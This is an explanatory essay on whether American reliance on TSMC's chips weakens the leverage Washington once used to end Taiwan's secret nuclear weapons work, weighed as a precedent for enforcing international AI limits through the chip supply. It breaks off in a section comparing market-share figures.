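# American Dependence on Taiwanese Chips and the Enforcement of AI Limits

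## Taiwan, its American protector and its chip industry

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people off the coast of China. China's government claims the island and reserves the right to take it by force. The United States is Taiwan's protector and main supplier of weapons, and it depends on Taiwan for chips. American companies design most of the chips that advanced AI systems run on, and one Taiwanese company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of those chips.

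In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials used Taiwan's need for protection to make it give up work on nuclear weapons. The United States needed little from Taiwan then and needs a great deal from it now, which may limit the episode's use as a model for how Washington could impose restrictions on AI abroad. Does American need for Taiwanese chips weaken the leverage that Taiwan's need for protection once gave?

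### Taiwan's status and the American commitment

*Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, traces Taiwan's odd legal position to a civil war. The Republic of China (ROC), still the official name of Taiwan's state, began on the Chinese mainland in 1912 and took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945. Four years later the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC), and the ROC government retreated to the island. It ruled there under martial law until 1987, and voters first elected a president directly in 1996. The PRC has never controlled Taiwan, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a separate brief on Taiwan's defence. The PRC's leader, Xi Jinping, says he will strive for peaceful reunification but will not renounce force.

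For two decades after the war, the ROC kept China's seat at the United Nations. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). The Assembly recognised the PRC's delegates as the only legitimate representatives of China and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the ROC's leader. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), argues that the vote also permanently settled who represents Taiwan. Taiwan's government disputes this reading, and the operative sentence that the ministry quotes does not contain the word "Taiwan". Taiwan has no seat and relies on the few governments that recognise it to speak for it at the UN, according to the Congressional Research Service.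 If states ever negotiated restrictions on AI there, Taiwan would have no vote, although most of the chips come from it.

The United States continued to recognise the ROC as the government of China until 1 January 1979, when President Jimmy Carter switched recognition to Beijing. The United States and the ROC had had a Mutual Defense Treaty since 1955, which either side could end with a year's notice. Carter gave that notice, and the treaty ended on 1 January 1980. Since then, no treaty has obliged American forces to fight for Taiwan.

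The remaining American commitment is a statute, the *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), in which the U.S. Congress undertook to make available the arms that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The President and Congress judge what Taiwan needs, so they control the size and timing of any sale. Congress made a weaker commitment on fighting, declaring a policy of keeping the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. If danger arises, the President must inform Congress, and the two then decide on "appropriate action", which could range from military intervention to a diplomatic protest. This lack of a clear commitment to fight is usually called strategic ambiguity.

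Congress also provided that American laws referring to foreign countries apply to Taiwan, despite the break in diplomatic relations. This lets a US licensing office treat Taiwan like any other state when sensitive goods are involved. Congress specifically barred agencies from using the break as a reason to refuse nuclear export licences.

Political scientists call a state in the American position a patron, and the weaker party that relies on it a client. The United States still arms Taiwan, and in December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion arms package for the island, the largest ever by value. But Taiwan has no enforceable promise that the United States would come to its defense, and America's freedom to withdraw its protection gives it bargaining power.

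### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, in California, use specialised software to design AI chips, laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. American firms dominate both chip design and the software used for it, as Liu describes in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is the largest foundry.

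In the foundry's factory, or fab, machines build the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use light to project the pattern for the finest layers. Other tools deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. American and Japanese companies make many of these tools, and Japanese and European companies supply much of the specialised material.

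A competitor could buy the same tools as TSMC and still not match it. Some chips on every wafer fail, and the yield, the share that work, determines whether a process is profitable. TSMC's engineers have learned over decades how to keep yields high, and they have help from companies nearby. *All-In on AI* (2026), by researchers at the Stimson Center, counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, covering design, fabrication, packaging and testing.

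A node is a generation of chipmaking technology, labelled in nanometres, such as 4 nm or 2 nm. The label once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. It no longer does (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), but a smaller number still means a newer and more capable process. Leading-edge chips are made on the newest nodes in volume production. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, according to the Stimson Center.

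A processor needs memory close by to be of much use for AI. Training a model means moving enormous amounts of data in and out of memory, and if the memory is too far away, the processor sits idle much of the time. Manufacturers therefore stack memory dies (a die is a single piece of patterned silicon) and place the stacks beside the processor on a shared base. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this high-bandwidth memory. Joining the processor dies and memory into one finished chip is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of it in Taiwan. So a processor made in an American fab may still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

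After the chips are tested, other companies mount them in servers, which go into data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that an advanced model requires tens of thousands of chips, along with the networking, cooling and electricity to keep them running.

Liu observes that Taiwan controls few of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, even though it operates the most sensitive factories. Several suppliers could in principle withhold what Taiwan needs, as people imagine Taiwan withholding chips from the United States. Its fabs would stall without ASML's machines. Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers use, and the Stimson Center reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Fabs also need helium, and Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's supply, halted production during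 the war in Iran in 2026.

### AI limits

An AI limit is a binding restriction on the development of AI or on its inputs. A training cap, for instance, would forbid any developer from using more than a set number of calculations to train one model. A chip-output cap would limit the number of AI chips foundries could make each year. An export ban stops sales to particular countries. National law already includes limits of this kind, such as the United States' October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

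A government that controls the supply of chips also loosely controls how large a model anyone can train, because the number of calculations in a training run depends on how many chips the developer has. That number is the number of chips, times the calculations each can do in a second, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. To illustrate with round numbers, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would do roughly 3 × 10^25 calculations. A developer with half as many chips would need twice the time.

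Sastry and colleagues make the broader case for enforcing AI limits through hardware. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and very few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. But they also note that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive over time, and that some dangerous specialised models need little computation.

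As of late November 2026, no binding international limit on AI development was in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in 2024, is designed to be binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and lets each state decide how far private companies must comply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. A week of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on a possible accord. Activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Even the binding rules that campaigners wanted would have covered weapons but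 not the training of large models. So for now, any limit that applies to Taiwan's fabs has to come from Taiwan's own law or from a foreign government with leverage over Taiwan.

### Dependence in both directions

The idea that Taiwan's exports protect it is older than the AI boom. Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited an electronics trade magazine in Asia, set it out in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), and the following year in a book, *Silicon Shield*. He argued that an attack on Taiwan would cut off much of the world's supply of computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He expected this to make China hesitate, and thought the United States would very probably step in, as it had in 1991 when Kuwait's oil was at stake. The Taipei Times (2009) traces the idea to the book and quotes Andy Grove, the former head of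 Intel, who called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

Addison's shield consisted largely of computers and networking equipment, and he listed TSMC alongside companies such as Acer and Quanta. In a later article for SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, he recalled that within a decade of the book Taiwanese firms had moved much of their laptop and phone manufacturing to China. Restrictions kept Taiwan's chip technology from moving there too. A client state's hold on its customers can evidently weaken in ten years if the work is easy to move.

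Analysts still dispute whether Taiwan's "silicon shield" would deter an attack. But if the United States has to defend Taiwan to protect its own interests, it cannot easily threaten to abandon the island when the two bargain. This is reverse dependence, in which the protector needs something that the protected party supplies.

Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening a loss or promising a gain. Roughly, a threat succeeds when p × L > C, where L is the loss the target would suffer if the threat were carried out, C is the loss it would suffer by giving way, and p is the threat's credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks it is to be carried out. Credibility falls when carrying out the threat would also hurt the party making it. An American withdrawal would harm Taiwan as much now as in the 1970s, so L has not shrunk. But if withdrawal led to a war or blockade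 that stopped the fabs, American companies would lose their chips. Officials in Taipei can work this out, which makes the threat less credible.

The same reasoning is much weaker for smaller threats. Delaying one arms sale puts no fab at immediate risk, and it may even leave the United States with weapons it can use elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes troops and aid as rival assets, meaning a government cannot use them in two places at once. The same is true of missiles.

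How far the American need for chips reduces p depends on how long the need would last. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a cut-off if it would be hurt before it could change its policies, and vulnerable if it would still be hurt after adjusting as well as it could. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but if one can open its own wells at moderate cost, only the other is badly vulnerable. Bargaining power depends more on vulnerability than on sensitivity, because a country that can soon manage without the other's goods only has to hold out until then.

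In *The End of the Long American Century*, Keohane and Nye (2025) restate their general rule that the less dependent side has the advantage. They also argue that a trade surplus can be a weakness, since the seller needs the buyer's market. Taiwan's large trade surplus with the United States should therefore favour Washington. But if the United States turned away Taiwan's leading-edge chips, it would have almost no other supplier, at least at first.

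Taiwan relies on the United States for arms and for the possibility that American forces would defend it. An American declaration that it would never fight for the island could do harm overnight, because it would change Beijing's calculations. A halt in arms deliveries would hurt slowly. The weapons Taiwan already has would still work, but few other governments will risk Beijing's anger to sell it more, and Taiwan would fall further behind each year as China's forces improved. By contrast, losing Taiwanese chips would hurt the United States within weeks or months, and the harm would then ease if fabs elsewhere could take over the work.

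## How Washington stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons work

In the 1970s Taiwan depended on the United States for protection and for most of the fuel for its nuclear power stations. American officials used this dependence to press Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. Taiwanese leaders gave assurances in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and after each one American officials or international inspectors found reason to doubt it. The work ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been informing for the CIA left for the United States with his family.

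Most of the evidence is American. The National Security Archive, a private research group at George Washington University, obtained many of the diplomatic cables, which William Burr edited for publication. The cables show in some detail what American officials knew and demanded, though censors removed some passages. They reveal much less about how Taiwanese leaders made decisions. Burr (1999) acknowledged in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* that the inner history of the programme "remains to be told".

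### The reactor and the 1972 estimate

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. American officials who dealt with Chiang Kai-shek in the following days found him shaken and convinced that American forces would not deter a nuclear attack on Taiwan. Mike Weber, a former State Department official, draws on official cables to recount this in *Taiwan's Nuclear History* (Thinking Taiwan). In 1967 Taiwan's defence ministry proposed a $140 million weapons programme. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, apparently talked him out of it by arguing that it would cost too much and provoke a confrontation with the United States. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

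Taiwan held back for fear of angering the United States, even before Washington had made any threats. But the military went ahead in smaller steps. In 1969 Canada sold a 40-megawatt research reactor to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), a nominally civilian laboratory controlled by the armed forces.

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and this reactor could produce plutonium. It ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. As the fuel burns, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which stays inside the spent fuel rods with intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, technicians dissolve the rods in a heavily shielded room, called a hot cell, and separate the plutonium chemically. This is called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess fuel to reuse it in power stations, so Taiwan could always give a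 civilian reason for wanting a reprocessing plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, kept the reactor under safeguards, which meant that its inspectors counted the fuel and checked that none was missing.

President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and later that year the State Department asked the CIA to assess whether Taiwan was seeking nuclear weapons. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) recounts that in November the CIA's analysts concluded that Taiwan intended to acquire the ability to build and test a nuclear device. They calculated that the Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though they thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They doubted that Taiwan would go on to test or stockpile bombs. Taiwanese leaders had begun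 to wonder how long American support would last, which gave them a reason to want a deterrent of their own, but an open weapons programme might end whatever support was left.

Other American analysts were less sure. In April 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau found that Taiwan had no current plans for systematic weapons development but might make them later. The department's scientists cautioned that a lack of hard evidence proved little. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taiwan wanted the materials, skills and equipment to assemble a bomb within a few months, but had not decided to build one. This made evidence harder to find, because there was no bomb and nearly every piece of equipment had some peaceful use.

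### Reprocessing plants and promises, 1973 to 1976

In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was negotiating with a German firm over a reprocessing plant. American officials feared that such a plant would damage Nixon's new relationship with Beijing, whatever Taiwan meant to do with it. At first they objected mildly, telling Taiwanese officials that the plant made no economic sense and would be hard to safeguard, and offering to support reprocessing of Taiwan's fuel abroad. On 15 January 1973 the American ambassador, Walter McConaughy, formally told Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan that Washington opposed the purchase.

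Then Washington received a report that Taiwan had already signed a contract with the German firm, Uhde. Taiwanese officials had described the plant as small, but other information suggested it could handle 50 tons of fuel a year. McConaughy went back to Shen and warned him that the plant could endanger Taiwan's nuclear power industry, and with it the wider economy. Meanwhile, American diplomats pressed the West German government. By 7 February the foreign ministry in Bonn had got Uhde to withdraw, and the next day Shen announced that Taiwan had decided against buying a plant. Burr leaves open whether Taiwan had given in to American pressure or had merely lost its supplier.

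Six months later, two Taiwanese nuclear officials went to Washington and described new plans for reprocessing. Abraham Friedman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told them to drop the plans. He explained that the IAEA had been under pressure since the UN seated Beijing in 1971 to end its remaining contacts with Taipei. A reprocessing plant would need constant and conspicuous inspection, which might force the agency to leave Taiwan altogether. Without inspectors, Friedman warned, Taiwan could lose its whole nuclear power programme.

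In October American officials learned that Taiwan was now talking to Belgian and French companies. A team of American diplomats and scientists toured the nuclear sites the next month and said that cooperation on nuclear power was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had definitely dropped the idea and would not be foolish enough to throw away American help. But William Gleysteen, the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy and a member of the team, could not rule out that someone in Taiwan would push the government back towards weapons work. He advised taking any further trouble directly to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son.

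In the summer of 1976, American diplomats in the Netherlands reported on talks over another reprocessing plant. The IAEA's head of safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, inspected the research reactor and suspected secret work at INER. In September the State Department protested and demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. American officials had previously threatened only nuclear cooperation. This time they also warned that Taiwan's broader relations with the United States, including security relations, could suffer, according to Weber's account in Thinking Taiwan. The United States was the main supplier of low-enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors, so it could also harm Taiwan without altering the defence treaty.

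Taiwan replied on 12 September with a note promising to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Ambassador Leonard Unger, McConaughy's successor, wanted to hear this from Premier Chiang in person. Unger thought Chiang tried to blur the question when they met, but Chiang gave the assurance, which covered even peaceful reprocessing research. A public declaration followed within days. The State Department had told Unger in advance not to call any assurance satisfactory, because the department planned to keep checking.

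Chiang seems to have anticipated this. In October he offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger was wary, partly because a permanent American presence might imply that the IAEA's inspectors were not good enough. But he saw a chance to send American inspection teams periodically, and these visits became Washington's main way of checking on the programme.

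### The 1977 inspection

The September pledge lasted less than four months. By 8 January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was still in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Frederick Chien, Taiwan's vice foreign minister, appeared bewildered when Unger raised it with him, and promised to find out what was happening. He may not have known. American officials suspected throughout that some scientists and officers wanted to continue weapons work whatever their political leaders had promised.

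An American team visited later that month. When it explained how much less nuclear research Washington would now accept, INER's leaders sat in silence for several minutes. The team looked closely at heavy-water production and at INER's "hot laboratory", which could separate small quantities of plutonium. Unger thought the team's report confirmed that Taiwan had decided to acquire the means to build a nuclear explosive, and he recommended a very strong stand against the entire research programme.

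The most worrying discovery was an exit port outside the safeguards at the research reactor's pond, where spent fuel rods cool after leaving the core. Inspectors try to watch every route out of the pond, but someone could have moved rods through this port to a hidden reprocessing laboratory without the IAEA knowing. An unnamed official, most likely an IAEA inspector, told a member of the American team about the port in March. Inspectors had found no missing fuel, and the port's existence did not prove that anyone had used it. But the agency's inspectors blamed a lack of Taiwanese cooperation for their failure to monitor it, and Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal it.

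The Carter administration, which had taken office in January, began to address Taiwan's nuclear work as a whole instead of treating each purchase or laboratory separately. On 26 March the State Department sent Unger a detailed script for a meeting with Chiang. Taiwan was to place all its present and future nuclear facilities and materials under its nuclear agreement with the United States, end all work leading to weapons-usable material, suspend the research reactor and hand over its plutonium. It was also to avoid any activity that American officials, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. The department also supplied a draft of the reply it wanted from Chiang. No record of the meeting was available when Burr published the cables, so it is unclear exactly what Unger threatened.

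Chiang accepted in April. His government ended the reprocessing deal with the Dutch firm, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the reactor. At the end of the month Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president that the crackdown had worked. Unger reported that Taiwan's leaders were making an honest, if reluctant, effort to comply. Few people at INER knew the real reason the reactor had closed, and the others had been told it was for routine maintenance. Victor Cheng, a Taiwanese nuclear official, soon pressed Washington for a restart because a long closure would make the staff suspicious.

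The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) sets out strict terms for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would ship all the reactor's spent fuel, at its own expense, to a site the United States chose. Until then, IAEA inspectors would measure the rods in the pond, witness each transfer to dry storage and seal the stores. The pond could never hold more than a quarter of a core, about 50 fuel elements. INER could not chemically analyse irradiated fuel until both governments had agreed how to tell such analysis from reprocessing. The reactor could run on natural uranium for up to two years while engineers studied whether it could switch to a fuel that posed less risk. American officials would keep their "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility on the island.

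### Enrichment and Chiang's complaint, 1978

Enriching uranium is the other route to a bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, and a weapon needs a much higher share of the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Laser isotope separation uses light of a precisely chosen colour to excite atoms or molecules of only one isotope, so that equipment can separate the two. In the summer of 1978, an American team found signs of research into this method in Taiwan. The team was particularly concerned about the military's Chungshan Institute, whose director did not want the visitors there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons.

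Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains the letter and Unger's accompanying talking points. Vance said that the laser work had raised serious doubts about whether Washington could support a pending export licence for new power reactors, and that he would have to consider ending nuclear exports altogether if anything similar happened again. Carter had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act that year, which let the executive branch suspend exports to a government that violated IAEA safeguards or its nuclear agreement with the United States. Unger was to ask for an assurance that no Taiwanese scientist, at home or abroad, would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production.

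It is doubtful whether Taiwan had broken its word in this case. The secret agreement of 1977 required it to stop developing enrichment capabilities, and American officials concluded that any laser separation work could contribute to such a capability. But Vance told Chiang that he saw no deliberate attempt to get around the agreement, because the status of laser research had been uncertain before the July visit. INER's research also appeared to comply with the agreement. However, American officials complained that after 15 months INER had still not converted its plutonium metal laboratory to another use.

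Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang said the United States ought to take his word, and that it could treat Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" because Taiwan was vulnerable and the relationship unique. He refused to discuss the details. But within a week he wrote to Vance that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and had no intention whatever of developing a nuclear device. American intelligence officials found the reply very reassuring and had no evidence of a weapons development programme, though they wanted to watch some of INER's projects closely. According to the National Security Archive, the American embassy nonetheless concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open.

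On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise Beijing. The United States also promised to withdraw its remaining forces from Taiwan by the end of April 1979, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment*. A week after the announcement, a State Department lawyer circulated a memorandum on the nuclear agreement that Washington and Taiwan were renegotiating. The agreement was to include a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The assurance would also cover the treaty that bans nuclear tests above ground and Taiwan's secret understandings with Washington from 1976 to 1978. Burr thinks some problems over this assurance may have lasted until late spring 1980.

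The assurance mattered because most governments no longer recognised the ROC, and the IAEA could not deal with it as an ordinary member state. A private promise to Washington and an inspection arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency served the purpose that treaty membership usually serves. They also made Washington the main judge of whether Taiwan was keeping its promise.

According to an embassy cable of January 1979, a senior Taiwanese official responded to the break in relations by arguing for nuclear weapons at a defence symposium, saying that Taiwan need not "keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others there strongly opposed him. In May another American team visited INER, found the staff highly cooperative and apparently saw nothing suspicious.

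### Slow compliance and the CIA's informant

Taiwan could also comply slowly. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* covers five years of talks about the research reactor, beginning with a 1977 agreement to study new fuel and the removal of the old rods. In 1980 an American laboratory completed a plan for the new fuel, but INER's engineers disparaged it and proposed a partial conversion instead. The United States did not get a written commitment to a work plan until June 1982.

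The reactor kept running well past the two years that Washington had allowed. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, a State Department memorandum from March 1986 (Negroponte 1986), reported that the reactor was discharging 180 spent rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. John Negroponte considered the safeguards adequate, but the rods still contained plutonium, which Taiwan could extract if it built a hot cell. The fuel shipments were still behind schedule in October 1987, judging by the title of a memorandum in a list of documents released by ISCAP (2014), a US government panel that hears appeals over classified records.

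By then Washington had a source inside INER, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. He had trained in the United States, earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee and returned to Taiwan in 1977. He led work there on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions, and he rose to be INER's deputy director. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung reports the account that Chang gave CNN in 2025. Chang said that a caller, whom he later understood to be from the CIA, invited him to lunch in 1969 or 1970, and that he declined. By his account, he agreed to talk in 1980, passed a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark at safehouses in Taipei and answered questions about recent projects. He also photographed sensitive documents.

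Chang has said that he feared a nuclear war with China and thought the programme was bad for Taiwan. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, by Lo and Chung, reports that he also described an ambitious plan to hide small nuclear weapons in the spare fuel tanks of Taiwanese fighter jets and use them against China. These claims come from one participant with a reputation to defend, and some Taiwanese still consider him a traitor. American officials did, however, find physical evidence of what INER was doing.

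INER had begun building a set of hot cells around 1987. In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan. According to The Diplomat, American officials thought his information had become so specific that Taiwanese intelligence would be able to identify him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. American officials then visited INER and found the hot cell facility. Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, so the claim that it was close to a bomb needs qualifying. Taiwan was close to having some of the equipment and knowledge it would need, but a hot cell has to run for some time before it produces enough material for a weapon.

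Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and the Reagan administration demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, dismantle the hot cell and shut the research reactor. Lee complied and gave President Ronald Reagan written guarantees. American specialists helped take apart the plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and irradiated fuel. Newspapers reported the story in March, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) noted that Taiwan had repeatedly denied any plan to build nuclear weapons. By late 1988 American officials no longer had serious concerns, according to The Diplomat, though they were still arranging to visit the Chungshan Institute's facilities that October.

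David Albright, a nuclear proliferation expert who has written a book about the programme, told CNN that Chang had given Washington evidence that Taiwan could not deny. American diplomats had badly wanted such evidence in 1977, when Unger asked the State Department what to say if Chiang Ching-kuo wanted to see proof. An earlier informant, a history professor with contacts in Taiwan's security agencies, told the American embassy in 1966 that Chiang Kai-shek himself was behind the weapons effort. Threats could produce a promise or close a known laboratory, but only inspectors and informants could find laboratories that Washington did not know about.

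### Why dependence gave leverage

In *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Burr (2007) argues that Washington could intervene repeatedly because Taiwan needed American protection. He thinks secrecy, Chiang's autocratic rule, fear of provoking Beijing and a broad international consensus against reprocessing may also have helped. Even so, he calls the results of the high-level protests incomplete.

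The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy offers a more exact theory in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), based on West Germany. A patron threatens to abandon its client militarily unless the client gives up its nuclear ambitions. Gerzhoy argues that this works if the client depends on the patron's forces and the patron assures the client that it will stay once the client complies. Without that assurance, the client may give up its nuclear ambitions and still lose the patron's protection.

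Taiwan depended on the United States but received very little assurance from it. The United States cut its troops on the island from about 8,000 to 4,619 by 1974, fewer than 1,000 by 1977 and none by the end of 1979. It also removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974. That September Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Gerald Ford asking him to reaffirm the defence treaty, and Ford offered only a general commitment to Taiwan's security. Chiang tried again a year later, and Ford's reply did not mention a security commitment, according to Weber in Thinking Taiwan. Chiang could reasonably expect American forces to leave regardless of what he did about reprocessing.

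By Gerzhoy's logic, threats of abandonment should have worked badly on Taiwan, and for a long time they did. Its leaders gave assurances and closed what inspectors had found, while people in its nuclear establishment looked for another route. Weber goes further and argues that American withdrawal prolonged the programme. The timing gives him some support, since INER began its last hot cells after the defence treaty had ended and after Washington had told Beijing, in 1982, that it would reduce arms sales to Taiwan. But Taiwan began its weapons work in the 1960s, when the treaty was in force and thousands of American troops were on the island. Fear of abandonment therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it probably made the programme harder to stop. In 1977, Unger warned Washington that Taiwan's nuclear behaviour would depend partly on how secure it felt.

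Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) covers sanctions more broadly, with Taiwan and South Korea as detailed cases. Miller argues that states that rely heavily on the United States for trade or security are vulnerable to American sanctions. Most leaders of such states foresee the penalty and never start a weapons programme, so the sanctions that governments impose tend to fall on states with less to lose. This makes sanctions look weaker than they are, because nobody counts the programmes that never began. It also means that sanctions are better at deterring new programmes than at stopping existing ones.

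Wu Ta-you's advice in 1967 is a small example of this kind of deterrence. Taiwan nevertheless began its nuclear work before Congress made sanctions much more likely in the late 1970s, which helps explain why such a dependent state took the risk. The hot cells of 1987 are harder to explain with this theory, because by then Taiwan had received explicit threats for more than a decade and depended on American arms as much as ever. Perhaps its nuclear officials expected to keep the project hidden. If so, improving the chances of catching them would have done more good than raising the penalty further.

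Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical of coercion between allies. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), he finds that alliances did less to stop nuclear programmes than other scholars had assumed, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States mattered more than its military reliance. The surviving cables partly support this. Most of the specific threats concerned reactor fuel, export licences and nuclear cooperation, and Vance's letter of September 1978 contains no threat to Taiwan's defence. But Washington was negotiating with Beijing, so Chiang had reason to fear for Taiwan's defence without an explicit threat, and the broader warning of 1976 did touch on security. The two kinds of dependence are difficult to separate because American officials could use both at once.

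Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* (2019) compares American policy towards the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and relates it to what each administration needed in the region. Washington pressed Taiwan so hard in the 1970s partly because it wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union, and a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered that partnership. Pakistan also relied on American money and weapons, but in the 1980s Washington needed its territory to supply fighters against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The United States therefore moderated its demands and kept sending aid while Pakistan's nuclear programme advanced.

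Taiwan had no such leverage over the United States. The United States did not need plutonium from INER, and no American industry depended on the research reactor. Halting nuclear exports would have cost American companies some reactor and fuel sales, but this loss would have been small compared with Taiwan's. Even reducing the defence commitment would have fit a policy that Washington was already pursuing to improve relations with Beijing. The United States also kept its leverage after Taiwan complied, because Taiwan, without a bomb, still needed American protection. It still relies on American arms today.

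Martial law also made it easier for Chiang to give way. He could accept foreign inspectors, sign secret agreements and close a reactor without telling parliament or most of the reactor's staff. The State Department helped by keeping its protests private. Both governments could therefore treat each retreat as a technical matter, and Chiang never had to defend one to voters.

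## What the United States needs TSMC for and how soon it could manage without

Taiwan's fabs make most of the newest chips that Nvidia, Apple and AMD sell, whereas its research reactor supplied no American company. The effect on American leverage depends on Taiwan's share of the chip supply and how quickly fabs elsewhere could replace it.

### Market shares

Published figures for TSMC's or Taiwan's share of the world's chip production range from about 60 percent to 99 percent. Most are defensible because they measure different things.

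The broadest measure of TSMC's market share covers all foundry work, from AI processors to cheap power-management chips. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Figures in the sixties usually date from earlier years; TrendForce put TSMC's share at 64.4 percent for 2024 and 69.9 percent for 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

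These are shares of revenue. TSMC's newest wafers sell for far more than wafers of simple chips, so its share of wafers is smaller. The figures also don't measure Taiwan's share, because TrendForce includes what TSMC sells from Arizona and Japan and lists Taiwan's other foundries separately. Foundry rankings leave out most of what Intel makes, since Intel mainly manufactures its own designs.

The usual figure of about 90 percent for leading-edge logic chips normally refers to chips made in fabs in Taiwan. The exact share depends on the date and on which process nodes are counted. A widely repeated figure of 92 percent is TSMC's share of logic chips at 10 nm or smaller, while TSMC counts only 7 nm and below as advanced. In January 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Taiwan made 97 percent of high-end chips. Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley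 has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation, calls this a slight overstatement of industry estimates.

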